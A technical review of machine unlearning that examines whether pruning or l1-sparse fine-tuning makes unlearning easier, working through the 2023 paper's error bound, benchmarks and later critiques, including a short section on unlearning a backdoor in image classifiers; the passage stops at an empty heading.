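# Model sparsity in machine unlearning: pruning and ℓ1-sparse fine-tuning

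## What machine unlearning is and how its success is measured

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It grew out of privacy law, which may require a company to delete a person's data after a model has been trained on it. Most researchers in the field look for better ways to change the model. Fewer study whether unlearning is easier in some models than in others.

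In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, a NeurIPS 2023 spotlight paper, Jia, Liu and colleagues argued that it is easier to make a neural network unlearn data when most of its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) are exactly zero. They asked whether one theoretically grounded and widely applicable technique could improve, on several criteria at once, the unlearning methods that take less computation than full retraining. They proposed two ways to use sparsity. The first, "prune first, then unlearn", sets most of the weights to zero and then runs an ordinary unlearning method. The second, ℓ1-sparse unlearning, trains the original dense network further with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In their measurements, both brought the results of these methods closer to those of full retraining.

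### From deletion requests to unlearning

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), known as the "right to be forgotten", entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds. These include withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

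Deleting a record from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) points to two known attacks on trained networks. A model inversion attack reconstructs what a typical member of a class looks like. A membership inference attack (MIA) uses a model's outputs to guess whether a particular record was in its training data. If the model predicts bankruptcy risk, membership alone may expose a person's financial history. Regulators might also go beyond requiring deletion and order a company to retrain a model that it built on unlawfully obtained data, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a law firm's summary of an opinion by the EU's data protection board.

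Unlearning also has uses besides protecting privacy. In *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2020) mention removing outliers and out-of-date records. Jia and colleagues also use unlearning to counter poisoned training data.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set is the training data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest. The obvious way to remove that influence is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. This is called exact unlearning, or Retrain. It is correct by construction because the forget set plays no part in training the new model.

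Retraining is also slow. Jia and colleagues needed about 42 minutes to retrain a small image classifier, and for very large models a new training run for every request is impractical. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a faster exact method called SISA. The developer splits the data into shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. On Purchase, a simple dataset, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points, although starting from a pretrained model recovered most of the lost accuracy. The speed-up also disappears when the forget set includes records from every shard.

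Approximate unlearning changes the existing model to try to match what Retrain would produce, with less computation. Training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so two runs on identical data end in different weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore compare distributions of models. Unlearning succeeds if training on a record and then unlearning it produces the same distribution as never training on it.

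*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), a report on a NeurIPS competition with nearly 1,200 teams, uses a graded version of this definition. For any set R of possible models, the probability that Retrain produces a model in R may be at most e^ε times the probability that the unlearning method does, plus δ, and the same bound must hold with the two exchanged. Exact unlearning is the case where ε and δ are both zero. For most approximate methods, nobody has derived the values of ε and δ, so researchers judge closeness to Retrain by experiment. Triantafillou and colleagues regard that measurement as a research problem in its own right.

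Jia and colleagues use two kinds of forget set. In class-wise forgetting, the set contains every training example of one class, such as all the pictures of ships, so a model retrained without it cannot learn to answer "ship". In random data forgetting, the set is a random 10% of the training data, drawn from all classes. A model retrained without it still recognises ships, including most of the ones it was not trained on.

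### Four approximate methods

The 2023 paper starts from four existing methods. The simplest is fine-tuning (FT), which continues training the model on the retain set, for ten passes through the data (epochs) in these experiments. FT never uses the forget set. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when training moves on to other data. The effect is weak because the weights already fit the retain set, so further training changes them little. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried FT on forget sets of 100 images, and the model's error on those images was 0% both before and after.

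Gradient ascent (GA) adjusts the model's weights to raise the loss, a numerical measure of the model's error, on the forget set, whereas ordinary training adjusts them to lower the loss. In a related method, the "amnesiac unlearning" of Graves and colleagues, the developer logs the weight change from every training batch and later subtracts the changes made by batches that contained the deleted data.

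Subtraction of this kind cannot be exact. Suppose a model is trained on three batches and the second batch's update is then subtracted. The third update remains, but it was computed from weights that the second batch had already changed, so the result differs from training on only the first and third batches. GA also has no mechanism to protect performance on the retain set.

Fisher forgetting (FF), which comes from Golatkar and colleagues, adds random noise to the weights. The new weights are

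w + (λσ²)^(1/4) · F^(−1/4) · n

where n is standard Gaussian noise, λ sets how much accuracy to trade for forgetting, and σ reflects the expected error of the approximation. F is the Fisher information, computed on the retain set. In practice it is one number per weight, and it measures how strongly the model's predictions on that data depend on the weight. Because the exponent is negative, the noise is largest on the weights that the retain set needs least. A weight with 16 times the Fisher information of another gets half as much noise. (Jia and colleagues describe the noise as depending on the fourth root of the Fisher matrix and leave out the inverse, which would put the most noise in the wrong place.) FF is hardly cheap, either. The Fisher computation runs poorly in parallel, and FF took about 38 minutes where Retrain took 42.

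Influence unlearning (IU) estimates, in a single step, where training would have ended up without the forget set. If the original model sits at a minimum of its training loss, the formula that Jia and colleagues derive reduces to

θ_u = θ_o − H⁻¹ g

Here θ_o denotes the original weights, θ_u the unlearned weights, and g the gradient of the average loss on the retain set. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the full training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At the minimum, the summed gradients of the forget and retain sets cancel, so a step that lowers the retain loss also raises the forget loss. IU therefore resembles one step of GA, except that the inverse Hessian lengthens the step in flat directions and shortens it in sharply curved ones.

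Izzo and colleagues compare the influence method with Newton's method, which uses the Hessian of the retain set alone and is exact for linear regression. The influence method needs only the Hessian of the full data, which a developer can compute before any request arrives. The method is harder to justify for deep networks. Its derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, as *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) notes, and the loss of a deep network is not convex. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute exactly for a deep network, so Jia and colleagues approximate it from first derivatives.

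### The five measures

Jia and colleagues score each method on the following measures:

- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of the forget set that the model gets wrong, that is, 1 minus its accuracy on the forget set.
- MIA-efficacy is the share of the forget set that a membership inference attack labels as non-training data: true negatives divided by the size of the forget set. The experimenters train the attack on equal numbers of retain-set and test-set examples, using the model's confidence in its predictions, and then apply it to the forget set.
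- Remaining accuracy (RA) is accuracy on the retain set.
- Test accuracy (TA) is accuracy on new data. In class-wise forgetting, the test set leaves out the forgotten class.
- Run time is the cost of the method, which they report in minutes for most datasets.

The target for unlearning accuracy, MIA-efficacy, RA and TA is whatever value Retrain has, so a higher unlearning accuracy is not necessarily better, despite the name. The "disparity average" is the mean of the absolute gaps to Retrain on these four measures, in percentage points, and excludes run time. Later work, such as *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), also averages gaps to Retrain over four measures, though researchers have come to doubt how much they can learn from simple membership attacks.

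### A worked example

One experiment uses ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A random 10% of the images are chosen to be forgotten. The Retrain model is trained without them but still classifies 94.59% of them correctly, so its UA is 5.41%. Its error on the test set is almost the same, at 5.58%, because the forgotten images are also new to it.

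A method that scores 50% here has failed because it leaves the model far worse on these images than a model that never trained on them. The abnormal errors could also make the images easier to identify, which Golatkar and colleagues call the Streisand effect. In class-wise forgetting, 50% would be much too low. Retrain has no training examples of the class, so it gets every image in the class wrong and the target is 100%.

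MIA-efficacy is also easy to misread. Retrain scores 13.12%, which means the attack labels almost 87% of the forgotten images as training data even though the model never trained on them. This happens because the attack relies on the model's confidence, and a good classifier is also confident about most new images.

The following table works out the disparity average for FT on the dense network.

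| Measure | Retrain | FT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA | 5.41% | 6.83% | 1.42 |
| MIA-efficacy | 13.12% | 14.97% | 1.85 |
| RA | 100.00% | 96.61% | 3.39 |
| TA | 94.42% | 90.13% | 4.29 |
| Disparity average | | | 2.74 |
| Run time | 42.15 min | 2.33 min | |

About 70% of FT's total gap comes from lost accuracy on the retain and test sets, and only 30% from the two measures of forgetting. The average combines all four, so it can hide a failure to forget. An unchanged original model that fits its training data perfectly and matches Retrain on the test set would have a disparity average of (5.41 + 13.12 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 4.6, even if the attack labelled every forgotten image as training data. FF scored 5.08 on the dense network, so by this measure it was probably worse than doing nothing. In random forgetting, it is therefore safer to read UA and MIA-efficacy separately than to rely on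 the average.

Matching Retrain's scores is also weaker than matching its distribution of models. Triantafillou and colleagues found that two unlearning algorithms can look alike overall but behave very differently on many individual examples.

### Pruning and sparsity

Weight sparsity is the share of a model's weights that are exactly zero. At 95% sparsity, one weight in twenty is nonzero. To prune a model, a developer chooses weights by some rule, sets them to zero and keeps them there. A pruning mask, which is a list of ones and zeros, marks which weights to keep and which to remove. The simplest rule is one-shot magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values all at once.

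A network can still work after losing many of its weights. The usual explanation is that large networks have many more weights than their task requires, so many different settings fit the data about equally well. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so a weight close to zero contributes little to the sum. Further training then lets the remaining weights make up for much of what pruning removed. Jia and colleagues point to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a dense network contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained by itself.

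High sparsity can reduce a model's accuracy. At 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10, Retrain's test accuracy drops from 94.42% to 93.33% in random forgetting and from 94.83% to 91.80% in class-wise forgetting. On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues stopped at 83% sparsity to preserve accuracy.

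## Pruning a network before unlearning

"Prune first, then unlearn" applies an unchanged unlearning method to a pruned network. The intuition, from Sijia Liu's slides *Empowering Machine Unlearning through Model Sparsity*, is that a sparse network has fewer weights for unlearning to modify, so approximate unlearning should come closer to Retrain. Jia and colleagues support this with an error bound for gradient ascent (GA) and, more convincingly, with experiments on image classifiers.

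### The error bound

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, had already analysed GA on dense networks, and the bound extends their result. They start from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, with one example per step:

θ_(i+1) = θ_i − η · g_i(θ_i)

Here θ_i are the weights before step i, η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and g_i(θ_i) is the gradient of the loss on that step's example.

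To separate out a deleted example's effect on later steps, Thudi and colleagues "unroll" the procedure: they express every gradient in terms of the initial weights θ_0. After two steps,

θ_2 ≈ θ_0 − η(g_0 + g_1) + η² H_1 g_0

where both gradients and the Hessian H_1 are now those at θ_0. The last term is a correction: the first step moved the weights by −ηg_0, which changed the second gradient by about −ηH_1g_0. After t steps,

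θ_t ≈ θ_0 − η Σ g_i + η² Σ H_i (g_0 + … + g_(i−1))

plus terms in η³ and higher powers, which they drop.

In the η sum, the order of the examples does not matter. A deleted example contributes its own gradient once per epoch, and a simple form of GA removes this contribution by adding those gradients back. The η² sum mixes the deleted example with all the others, and computing the affected terms would take about as much work as retraining. GA therefore leaves them in place, and the size of the whole η² sum estimates the resulting error.

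Jia and colleagues repeat the calculation for a network with a pruning mask m. They bound the length of the η² sum by adding up the lengths of its terms. A Hessian can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, so that value replaces each H_i. They then assume that the gradients up to step i account for a share i/t of the total movement of the weights. These shares add up to (t−1)/2, which gives

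error ≤ (η²/2)(t−1) · ‖m⊙(θ_t−θ_0)‖ · σ(m)

- The error is the distance between the weights of the GA-unlearned model and those of the retrained model.
- t is the number of training steps.
- θ_t−θ_0 is the change in the weights over training. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication weight by weight, so m⊙(θ_t−θ_0) keeps only the changes in surviving weights, and ‖·‖ is the length of the resulting vector.
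- σ(m) is the largest singular value of the Hessian among the surviving weights, a measure of how sharply the loss curves.

Both papers make a small error in the bound's constant. The total movement is about −η times the sum of the gradients, so the substitution should divide by η, and the bound should begin with η/2. The error does not affect a comparison of dense and sparse networks trained at the same learning rate.

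Suppose a network has 100 weights and training moves each of them by 0.1. The length of the change is √(100 × 0.01) = 1. If pruning leaves only five weights and each still moves by 0.1, the length is √(5 × 0.01), or about 0.22. With σ unchanged, 95% sparsity therefore multiplies the bound by √0.05, a reduction of more than three quarters.

### Limits of the bound

Lowering an upper bound on the unlearning error does not necessarily lower the error. When Thudi and colleagues penalised large weights during training, the penalty lowered an upper bound on how far the weights could move, but their estimate of the unlearning error rose in most cases. The estimate can also be far from the measured error. For DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained on film reviews, the estimate was 85.10, while the measured distance to the retrained weights was 4.35. The estimate did rank dense networks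 well, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.998 between estimated and measured error in several tests. Jia and colleagues judge their sparse networks by accuracy and membership inference, not by weight distance, so their experiments do not test the bound directly.

The dropped terms are another weakness. Thudi and colleagues justify dropping them because the learning rate η is small, but the number of terms grows with training. After t steps, the η² sum has about t²/2 products and the η³ sum about t³/6. For CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues list 182 epochs in batches of 256, or about 35,000 steps, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1. Over that many steps, a small learning rate alone does not make the higher-order terms negligible.

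The factor of 0.22 is optimistic too. A sparse network has fewer weights to fit the same data, so each may have to change more. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, which probably include many that changed a lot in training. The sparse network also starts from a different point, which may change σ.

The bound covers only deleting a single example by adding back gradients from the start of training, but in the experiments GA starts from the trained weights and runs for five epochs on a whole forget set. A smaller weight distance also may not improve other measures of forgetting. Across 27 sets of models, Thudi and colleagues found correlations of only −0.29 (CIFAR-10) and −0.02 (CIFAR-100) between weight distance and a membership inference score.

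For privacy, the proof's most important omission is what the mask m may reveal about the forget set. The proof fixes m before training and gives the same m to the retrained model, so comparing the unlearned and retrained models does not detect any such information. The omission would be harmless if the mask were chosen without using data, but most pruning methods derive it from a trained network.

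### Choosing a pruning method

Jia and colleagues set three criteria for a pruning method: it should depend as little as possible on the forget set, preserve test accuracy and require little computation. They compare three methods.

| Method | How it chooses weights | Dependence on the forget set | Test accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynFlow | Scores the weights of an untrained network without using any data | None | Slightly lower | Moderate |
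| One-shot magnitude pruning (OMP) | Removes the smallest weights of the trained network in one go | Some | Competitive | Lowest |
| Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) | Alternates training and pruning over many rounds | Strongest | Best | Highest |

Jia and colleagues then ran fine-tuning (FT) on networks from each method at 75% and 95% sparsity. FT produced more forgetting on the SynFlow and OMP networks than on the dense one. On IMP networks, forgetting did not improve, and the scores got worse as sparsity rose. They attribute this to IMP's repeated use of the full training set. That explanation is plausible, but IMP networks differ from the others in more than their masks, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

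OMP generally came closer to Retrain than SynFlow did, and became the default. The choice is a compromise because only SynFlow satisfies the proof's assumption that the mask contains no information from the forget set.

### Results on image classifiers

The main experiment uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 95% sparsity. In class-wise forgetting, where the target for unlearning accuracy (UA) is 100%, all four approximate methods moved closer to Retrain.

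| Method | UA, dense | UA, sparse | Disparity average, dense | Disparity average, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 22.53% | 73.64% | 25.78 | 11.50 |
| GA | 93.08% | 98.09% | 7.12 | 6.41 |
| Fisher forgetting (FF) | 79.93% | 94.83% | 5.32 | 1.98 |
| Influence unlearning (IU) | 87.82% | 99.47% | 5.41 | 1.10 |

UA rose most for FT, but the model still correctly classified about a quarter of the images in the class it was meant to forget. IU on the sparse network came close to Retrain on all four measures. The gains were smaller in random data forgetting: the disparity average fell from 2.74 to 1.92 for FT, from 4.26 to 3.05 for GA, from 5.08 to 4.50 for FF and from 4.07 to 3.08 for IU.

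GA, the only method the bound covers, improved least in class-wise forgetting. It forgot more on the sparse network than on the dense one, but its accuracy on the retain set fell from 92.60% to 87.74%.

Jia and colleagues compare each sparse result with a sparse Retrain, whose test accuracy in class-wise forgetting is 3 points lower than that of the dense Retrain. A developer who starts with a dense model may care more about the comparison with the dense Retrain. On that comparison, the sparse disparity averages are about 11.0 for FT, 1.6 for FF, 1.9 for IU and 7.2 for GA, so FT, FF and IU still gain from sparsity but GA does not.

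Pruning before unlearning also helps on other networks and datasets, but it helps most with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The next table gives UA for class-wise FT. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network and dataset | Sparsity | UA, dense | UA, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 22.53% | 73.64% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 95% | 11.48% | 51.93% |
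| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 95% | 15.00% | 46.39% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 83% | 63.60% | 74.66% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 83.10% | 91.67% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 49.76% | 57.84% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 28.00% | 34.94% |

In four of the seven cases, the gain is between 7 and 11 points. For VGG-16, an older image network, the gain is smaller than the 8.16-point standard deviation of the dense model's result across trials, and the sparse model still classifies about 65% of the forgotten class correctly.

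Random forgetting on CIFAR-100 is harder still. Pruning raised FT's UA from 0.78% to 8.37%, but this was far below the sparse Retrain's 27.64%. GA and IU scored lower than FT, at 3.92% and 6.01%.

### The cost of making the sparse model

Jia and colleagues report a run time of 2.52 minutes for class-wise FT, against 43.23 minutes for Retrain. The FT figure appears to exclude the time needed to make the model sparse. If Retrain uses the 182 epochs that they list for their pruning experiments, one epoch takes about 0.24 minutes, so the ten epochs of FT take about 2.4 minutes, which is almost all of the reported time.

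The uncounted computation could be large. Removing 95% of the weights at once normally requires further training to restore accuracy, and the listed settings suggest a full training run. A company that already uses a sparse model has done this training before any deletion request arrives. For a single request, a company with a dense model might do better to spend the same computation on Retrain.

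### Removing a backdoor

Jia and colleagues also tested pruning on poisoned data. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model behaves normally on images without the patch but predicts the chosen class for images with it. In this experiment, 10% of the training data was poisoned, and the poisoned images formed the forget set.

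Before unlearning, the attack succeeded every time at every level of sparsity, so pruning alone did not remove the backdoor. FT lowered the success rate with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and the effect was stronger once sparsity reached 90%. ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which started from the dense network, also lowered it. The attack's success rate is a more direct test than UA or membership inference because it measures the harmful behaviour itself. The test assumes that the developer has already identified the poisoned images, which may be harder in practice than unlearning them.

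### Does the mask remember deleted data?

The bound does not account for the mask, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) study in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*. They argue that deleted data influenced which weights were pruned, so a person who withdraws data should be able to have that influence removed too. Ordinary unlearning on a sparse network cannot remove it because the pruned weights stay frozen at zero. Their benchmark is to retrain on the retain set and then prune again.

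Their cheaper alternative, "un-pruning", works in rounds:

1. Give the pruned weights nonzero values again, either their original starting values or random ones.
2. Run any unlearning method on the whole network.
3. Restore a few percent of the pruned positions, choosing those whose weights are now largest, and set the rest back to zero.
4. After the last round, prune the smallest weights until the network returns to its original sparsity.

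For example, if a network starts at 60% sparsity, three rounds that each restore 5% of positions would lower its sparsity to 45%, and the last step would return it to 60%. At 95% sparsity, retraining and pruning again took 39,235 seconds, while un-pruning took between 48 and 1,779 seconds, depending on the unlearning method.

The evidence that masks carry information about deleted data is weaker than the argument for it. Xiao and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 to 60% sparsity twice, once with all the data and once without 5% of it, and found that about 58% of the pruned positions overlapped. They do not define overlap. If it means the share of one mask's pruned positions that are also pruned in the other, two independent random masks would overlap by 60%, so the two masks were no more alike than random ones. If it means the number of positions pruned in both masks divided by the number pruned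 in either, random masks would overlap by about 43%, so the two masks were partly alike.

On either reading, the figure does not show that the deleted data caused the difference. Showing that would require training twice on the same data with different random seeds to measure how much the masks differ. Xiao and colleagues report no such control and list the same seed, 42, for every setting. Removing 5% of the data also changes the make-up of most batches, so the two runs would diverge even if the deleted examples were unremarkable. Xiao and colleagues' masks come from the lottery ticket procedure, a form of IMP, which Jia and colleagues had rejected because it depends heavily on the training data.

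It is also unclear how well un-pruning works. One test measures the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from the retrained and re-pruned network. At 40% sparsity, the divergence was 19.06 for the original sparse network and 19.05 after un-pruning with GA. It fell below 19 with only two of the six unlearning methods.

Xiao and colleagues' warning about membership inference attacks (MIA) bears more directly on the 2023 results. When they varied the ratio of retain-set to test-set examples in the attack's training data by up to 5%, they could push some scores anywhere between 0 and 1, even for retrained models. Jia and colleagues keep the two groups equal, and their MIA-efficacy for Retrain in random forgetting barely varies between trials (a standard deviation of 0.14 points). The score is therefore repeatable under their set-up, but it might change under a slightly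 different one. This problem does not affect UA, which shows the largest gains from sparsity.

### Pruning before or after unlearning

A developer who wants a small model could also unlearn first and prune afterwards. In *PruneForget*, Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026) compared the two orders using structured pruning, which removes whole channels and so speeds up the network on ordinary hardware. They removed half the channels of a ResNet-18 and unlearned with SFRon, which alternates forgetting steps with training on the retain set. Their benchmark was a model retrained without the forget set and then pruned.

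When the forget set was a random 10% of CIFAR-10, pruning before unlearning left an average gap of 6.70 points from the benchmark across UA, retain-set accuracy and test accuracy, compared with 0.07 points when unlearning came first. Pruning first overshot the benchmark on the forget set, where the model got 20.88% of examples wrong instead of 6.03%. Un-pruning left an average gap of 1.14 points in the same test.

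Much of the advantage of unlearning first may come from the training that accompanies pruning. When Tai and colleagues pruned the original model without any unlearning step, the gap was only 0.43. That model got 5.15% of the forget set wrong but nothing in the retain set, which suggests that the pruning stages trained only on the retain set and so acted as a long round of fine-tuning. When pruning came last, this training could also repair any damage from SFRon. The comparison does not include SFRon on an unpruned network, so it does not show whether sparsity made unlearning easier or harder, but it does show that pruning first can be the worse choice when the aim is a small model.

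## Fine-tuning with an ℓ1 penalty

Unlike pruning, ℓ1-sparse unlearning does not require the developer to choose a level of sparsity in advance. It also has no fixed mask, so the error bound for pruned networks does not cover it. Jia and colleagues list the lack of a guarantee as a limitation, and the evidence for the method is therefore experimental.

### How the penalty works

The method looks for the weights θ that minimise

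L(θ) + γ‖θ‖₁

Here L is the loss on the retain set, ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from the original weights. One step of gradient descent changes a single weight θ_i to

θ_i − η · ∂L/∂θ_i − ηγ · sign(θ_i)

The last term moves the weight towards zero by ηγ, whether the weight is 0.001 or 1. The weight can stay in place only if shrinking it would raise the retain loss by at least γ per unit. The more familiar ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so it barely changes small weights.

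For class-wise forgetting on CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues fine-tune with a learning rate of η = 0.01 and set the penalty strength γ to about 0.0005. If ℓ1-sparse unlearning uses the same learning rate, the penalty moves each weight 0.000005 toward zero per step. Ten epochs over 45,000 retained images in batches of 256 take about 1,760 steps, for a total of about 0.0088. Over the same steps, an ℓ2 penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖² would shrink every weight by about 0.9%. A weight of 0.005 that doesn't affect the loss on the retained data would reach zero under ℓ1 but lose less than 0.00005 under ℓ2.

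Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, could make the pull much larger. At the common momentum value of 0.9, a constant pull grows about tenfold, here from 0.0088 to 0.088. The paper reports this momentum value for its pruning experiments but not for unlearning. A standard initialisation gives the weights in ResNet-18's widest layers a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the trained weights had a similar spread, a pull of 0.0088 could reduce about a third of them to zero, and a pull of 0.088 nearly all of them, except where training on the retain data counteracted it.

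ℓ1-sparse fine-tuning does not necessarily produce a sparse network. A step of fixed size usually overshoots zero, so an unneeded weight ends up very close to zero but not exactly there. Setting such weights to exactly zero would require a hard threshold, which Jia and colleagues do not apply. In their backdoor experiment, they plot the method at 0% sparsity.

The forget set never enters the loss. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (Dine, Furon and Faure, 2025) makes this explicit by rewriting several unlearning methods as constrained problems. There, ℓ1-sparse unlearning minimises ‖θ‖₁ while keeping the retain loss at or below its original value. The method therefore removes whatever is not needed to keep that loss down. This suits class-wise forgetting. If the forgotten class is ships, the retain set contains none, so the constraint does little to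 protect the weights that recognise them. In random forgetting, the retain set still contains ships, and recognising them takes most of the same weights as recognising the forgotten ones.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A strong penalty also damages knowledge that the model should keep. Jia and colleagues searched for γ between 0.00001 and 0.1, weighing test accuracy against unlearning accuracy (UA), and compared three schedules. The table shows their results for random forgetting on CIFAR-10. The disparity average is calculated from the four gaps to Retrain.

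| Method | UA | MIA-efficacy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Disparity average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 5.41% | 13.12% | 100.00% | 94.42% | 0 |
| Constant γ | 6.60% | 14.64% | 96.51% | 87.30% | 3.33 |
| Growing γ | 3.80% | 8.75% | 97.13% | 90.63% | 3.16 |
| Decaying γ | 5.35% | 12.71% | 97.39% | 91.26% | 1.56 |

Plain fine-tuning (FT) had a disparity average of 2.74 in the same test, so only the decaying schedule improved on it. The paper's explanation is that a strong early penalty promotes sparsity and the later epochs then restore accuracy.

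The printed formula for the decaying schedule does not quite fit that explanation. With t as the epoch and T as the number of epochs, the growing schedule is (2t/T)γ, which rises from 0 to 2γ and averages γ. The decaying schedule is printed as (2 − 2t/(2T))γ, which falls from 2γ to γ and averages 1.5γ. The mirror image of the growing schedule would be (2 − 2t/T)γ, which falls to zero. The extra 2 in the denominator is probably a misprint. If it is not, the decaying schedule also applied 50% more total penalty than the growing one, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule's shape.

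The close match in UA (5.35% against 5.41%) is also weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. Retrain does about as badly on the forgotten images as on new ones, but the ℓ1-sparse model gets 8.74% of the test images wrong and only 5.35% of the forgotten ones, a difference of 3.4 points, compared with 3.0 points for FT. By this measure, the penalty preserved more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than FT did, but it did not remove more memory of the forgotten images.

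### Results against plain fine-tuning

The 77% gain in unlearning efficacy reported in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. In class-wise forgetting on CIFAR-10, UA rose from 22.53% with FT to 100% with the penalty, with almost the same run time (2.52 minutes with FT and 2.53 with the penalty). The next table gives UA for class-wise forgetting on other networks and datasets, where the target is always 100%. Swin Transformer is an image model with a different architecture from the ResNets, and Jia and colleagues trained it from scratch, which may explain its low test accuracy.

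| Network and dataset | UA, FT | UA, pruning then FT | UA, ℓ1-sparse | Test accuracy, ℓ1-sparse | Test accuracy, Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 22.53% | 73.64% | 100.00% | 93.40% | 94.83% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 15.00% | 46.39% | 93.11% | 70.68% | 73.74% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 11.48% | 51.93% | 100.00% | 95.88% | 95.71% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 63.60% | 74.66% | 99.85% | 68.01% | 69.49% |
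| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | 83.10% | 91.67% | 98.57% | 90.18% | 92.22% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 49.76% | 57.84% | 96.46% | 92.83% | 94.18% |
| Swin Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 8.56% | not reported | 98.80% | 80.20% | 80.14% |

The penalty outperformed pruning followed by FT in all six cases where the two can be compared, and it requires no separate pruning stage. It usually lowered test accuracy by one to three percentage points. On ImageNet, retain accuracy was 68.07%, compared with 71.75% for Retrain.

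The penalty also improved random forgetting on CIFAR-100, where FT had forgotten little even after pruning. It raised UA to 20.77%, against a target of 24.76%. Here the penalty did remove memory, since the difference between the error rates on test and forgotten images fell from about 24 points with FT to 8. MIA-efficacy reached only 36.80%, against 49.80% for Retrain, so the membership attack still classified many of the forgotten images as training data.

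Jia and colleagues also used the method to improve transfer learning, which means reusing a trained network for a new task. Earlier work had shown that some ImageNet classes make a network less useful for other tasks, and that retraining without them helps. The team removed 100, 200 or 300 classes from a ResNet-18, froze the network and trained a new final layer on another dataset. With 300 classes removed, accuracy rose from 85.70% to 86.26% on a set of pet photographs and from 46.55% to 47.37% on a set of scenes. Retraining gave almost the same accuracy (86.32% and 47.31%) but took about twice as long. The gains are under one percentage point, and the team reported no error bars.

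### Would better fine-tuning do as well?

The 77-point gain depends on how badly FT performed, which in turn depends on its settings. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, ran both methods as baselines for their own method, GSUO. When they removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, FT and ℓ1-sparse unlearning both reduced accuracy on that class to 0%. FT kept 85.04% accuracy on the other classes, while ℓ1-sparse unlearning kept 81.26%. On a set of celebrity faces, both again made the model forget the chosen person completely, but accuracy on new photographs of the other people was 86.78% with FT and 76.00% with ℓ1-sparse unlearning. Because FT already achieved complete forgetting in these tests, adding the penalty only reduced accuracy on the other classes and people.

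The same paper also tests random forgetting. It measures the gap between a model's accuracy on the forgotten images and its accuracy on test images, which should be close to zero after successful unlearning. The table gives this gap in percentage points, with positive values meaning higher accuracy on the forgotten images. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and ViT is a transformer for images.

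| Network and dataset | Retrain | FT | ℓ1-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 15.77 | 7.82 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.09 | 37.69 | 36.3 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 8.22 | 8.06 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 0.05 | 20.39 | 21.05 |

The penalty halved the difference on CIFAR-10 but had almost no effect elsewhere. These models started from pretrained networks, unlike most of those in the 2023 paper. Li and colleagues may also have tuned the older methods less carefully than their own, and ℓ1-sparse unlearning is sensitive to γ. Even so, the results suggest that the large gains on CIFAR-100 in 2023 do not necessarily carry over to other networks and settings.

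A much larger benchmark, *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), supports tuning FT properly. It compared 18 methods on five datasets and two networks, with ten random initialisations and a search over 300 combinations of settings, and produced more than 100,000 models. FT was a reliable baseline when its settings were chosen well, whereas gradient ascent (GA), another baseline in the 2023 paper, performed poorly throughout. The benchmark does not include ℓ1-sparse unlearning, so it does not show whether the penalty improves on a well-tuned FT.

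### Attacks on individual examples

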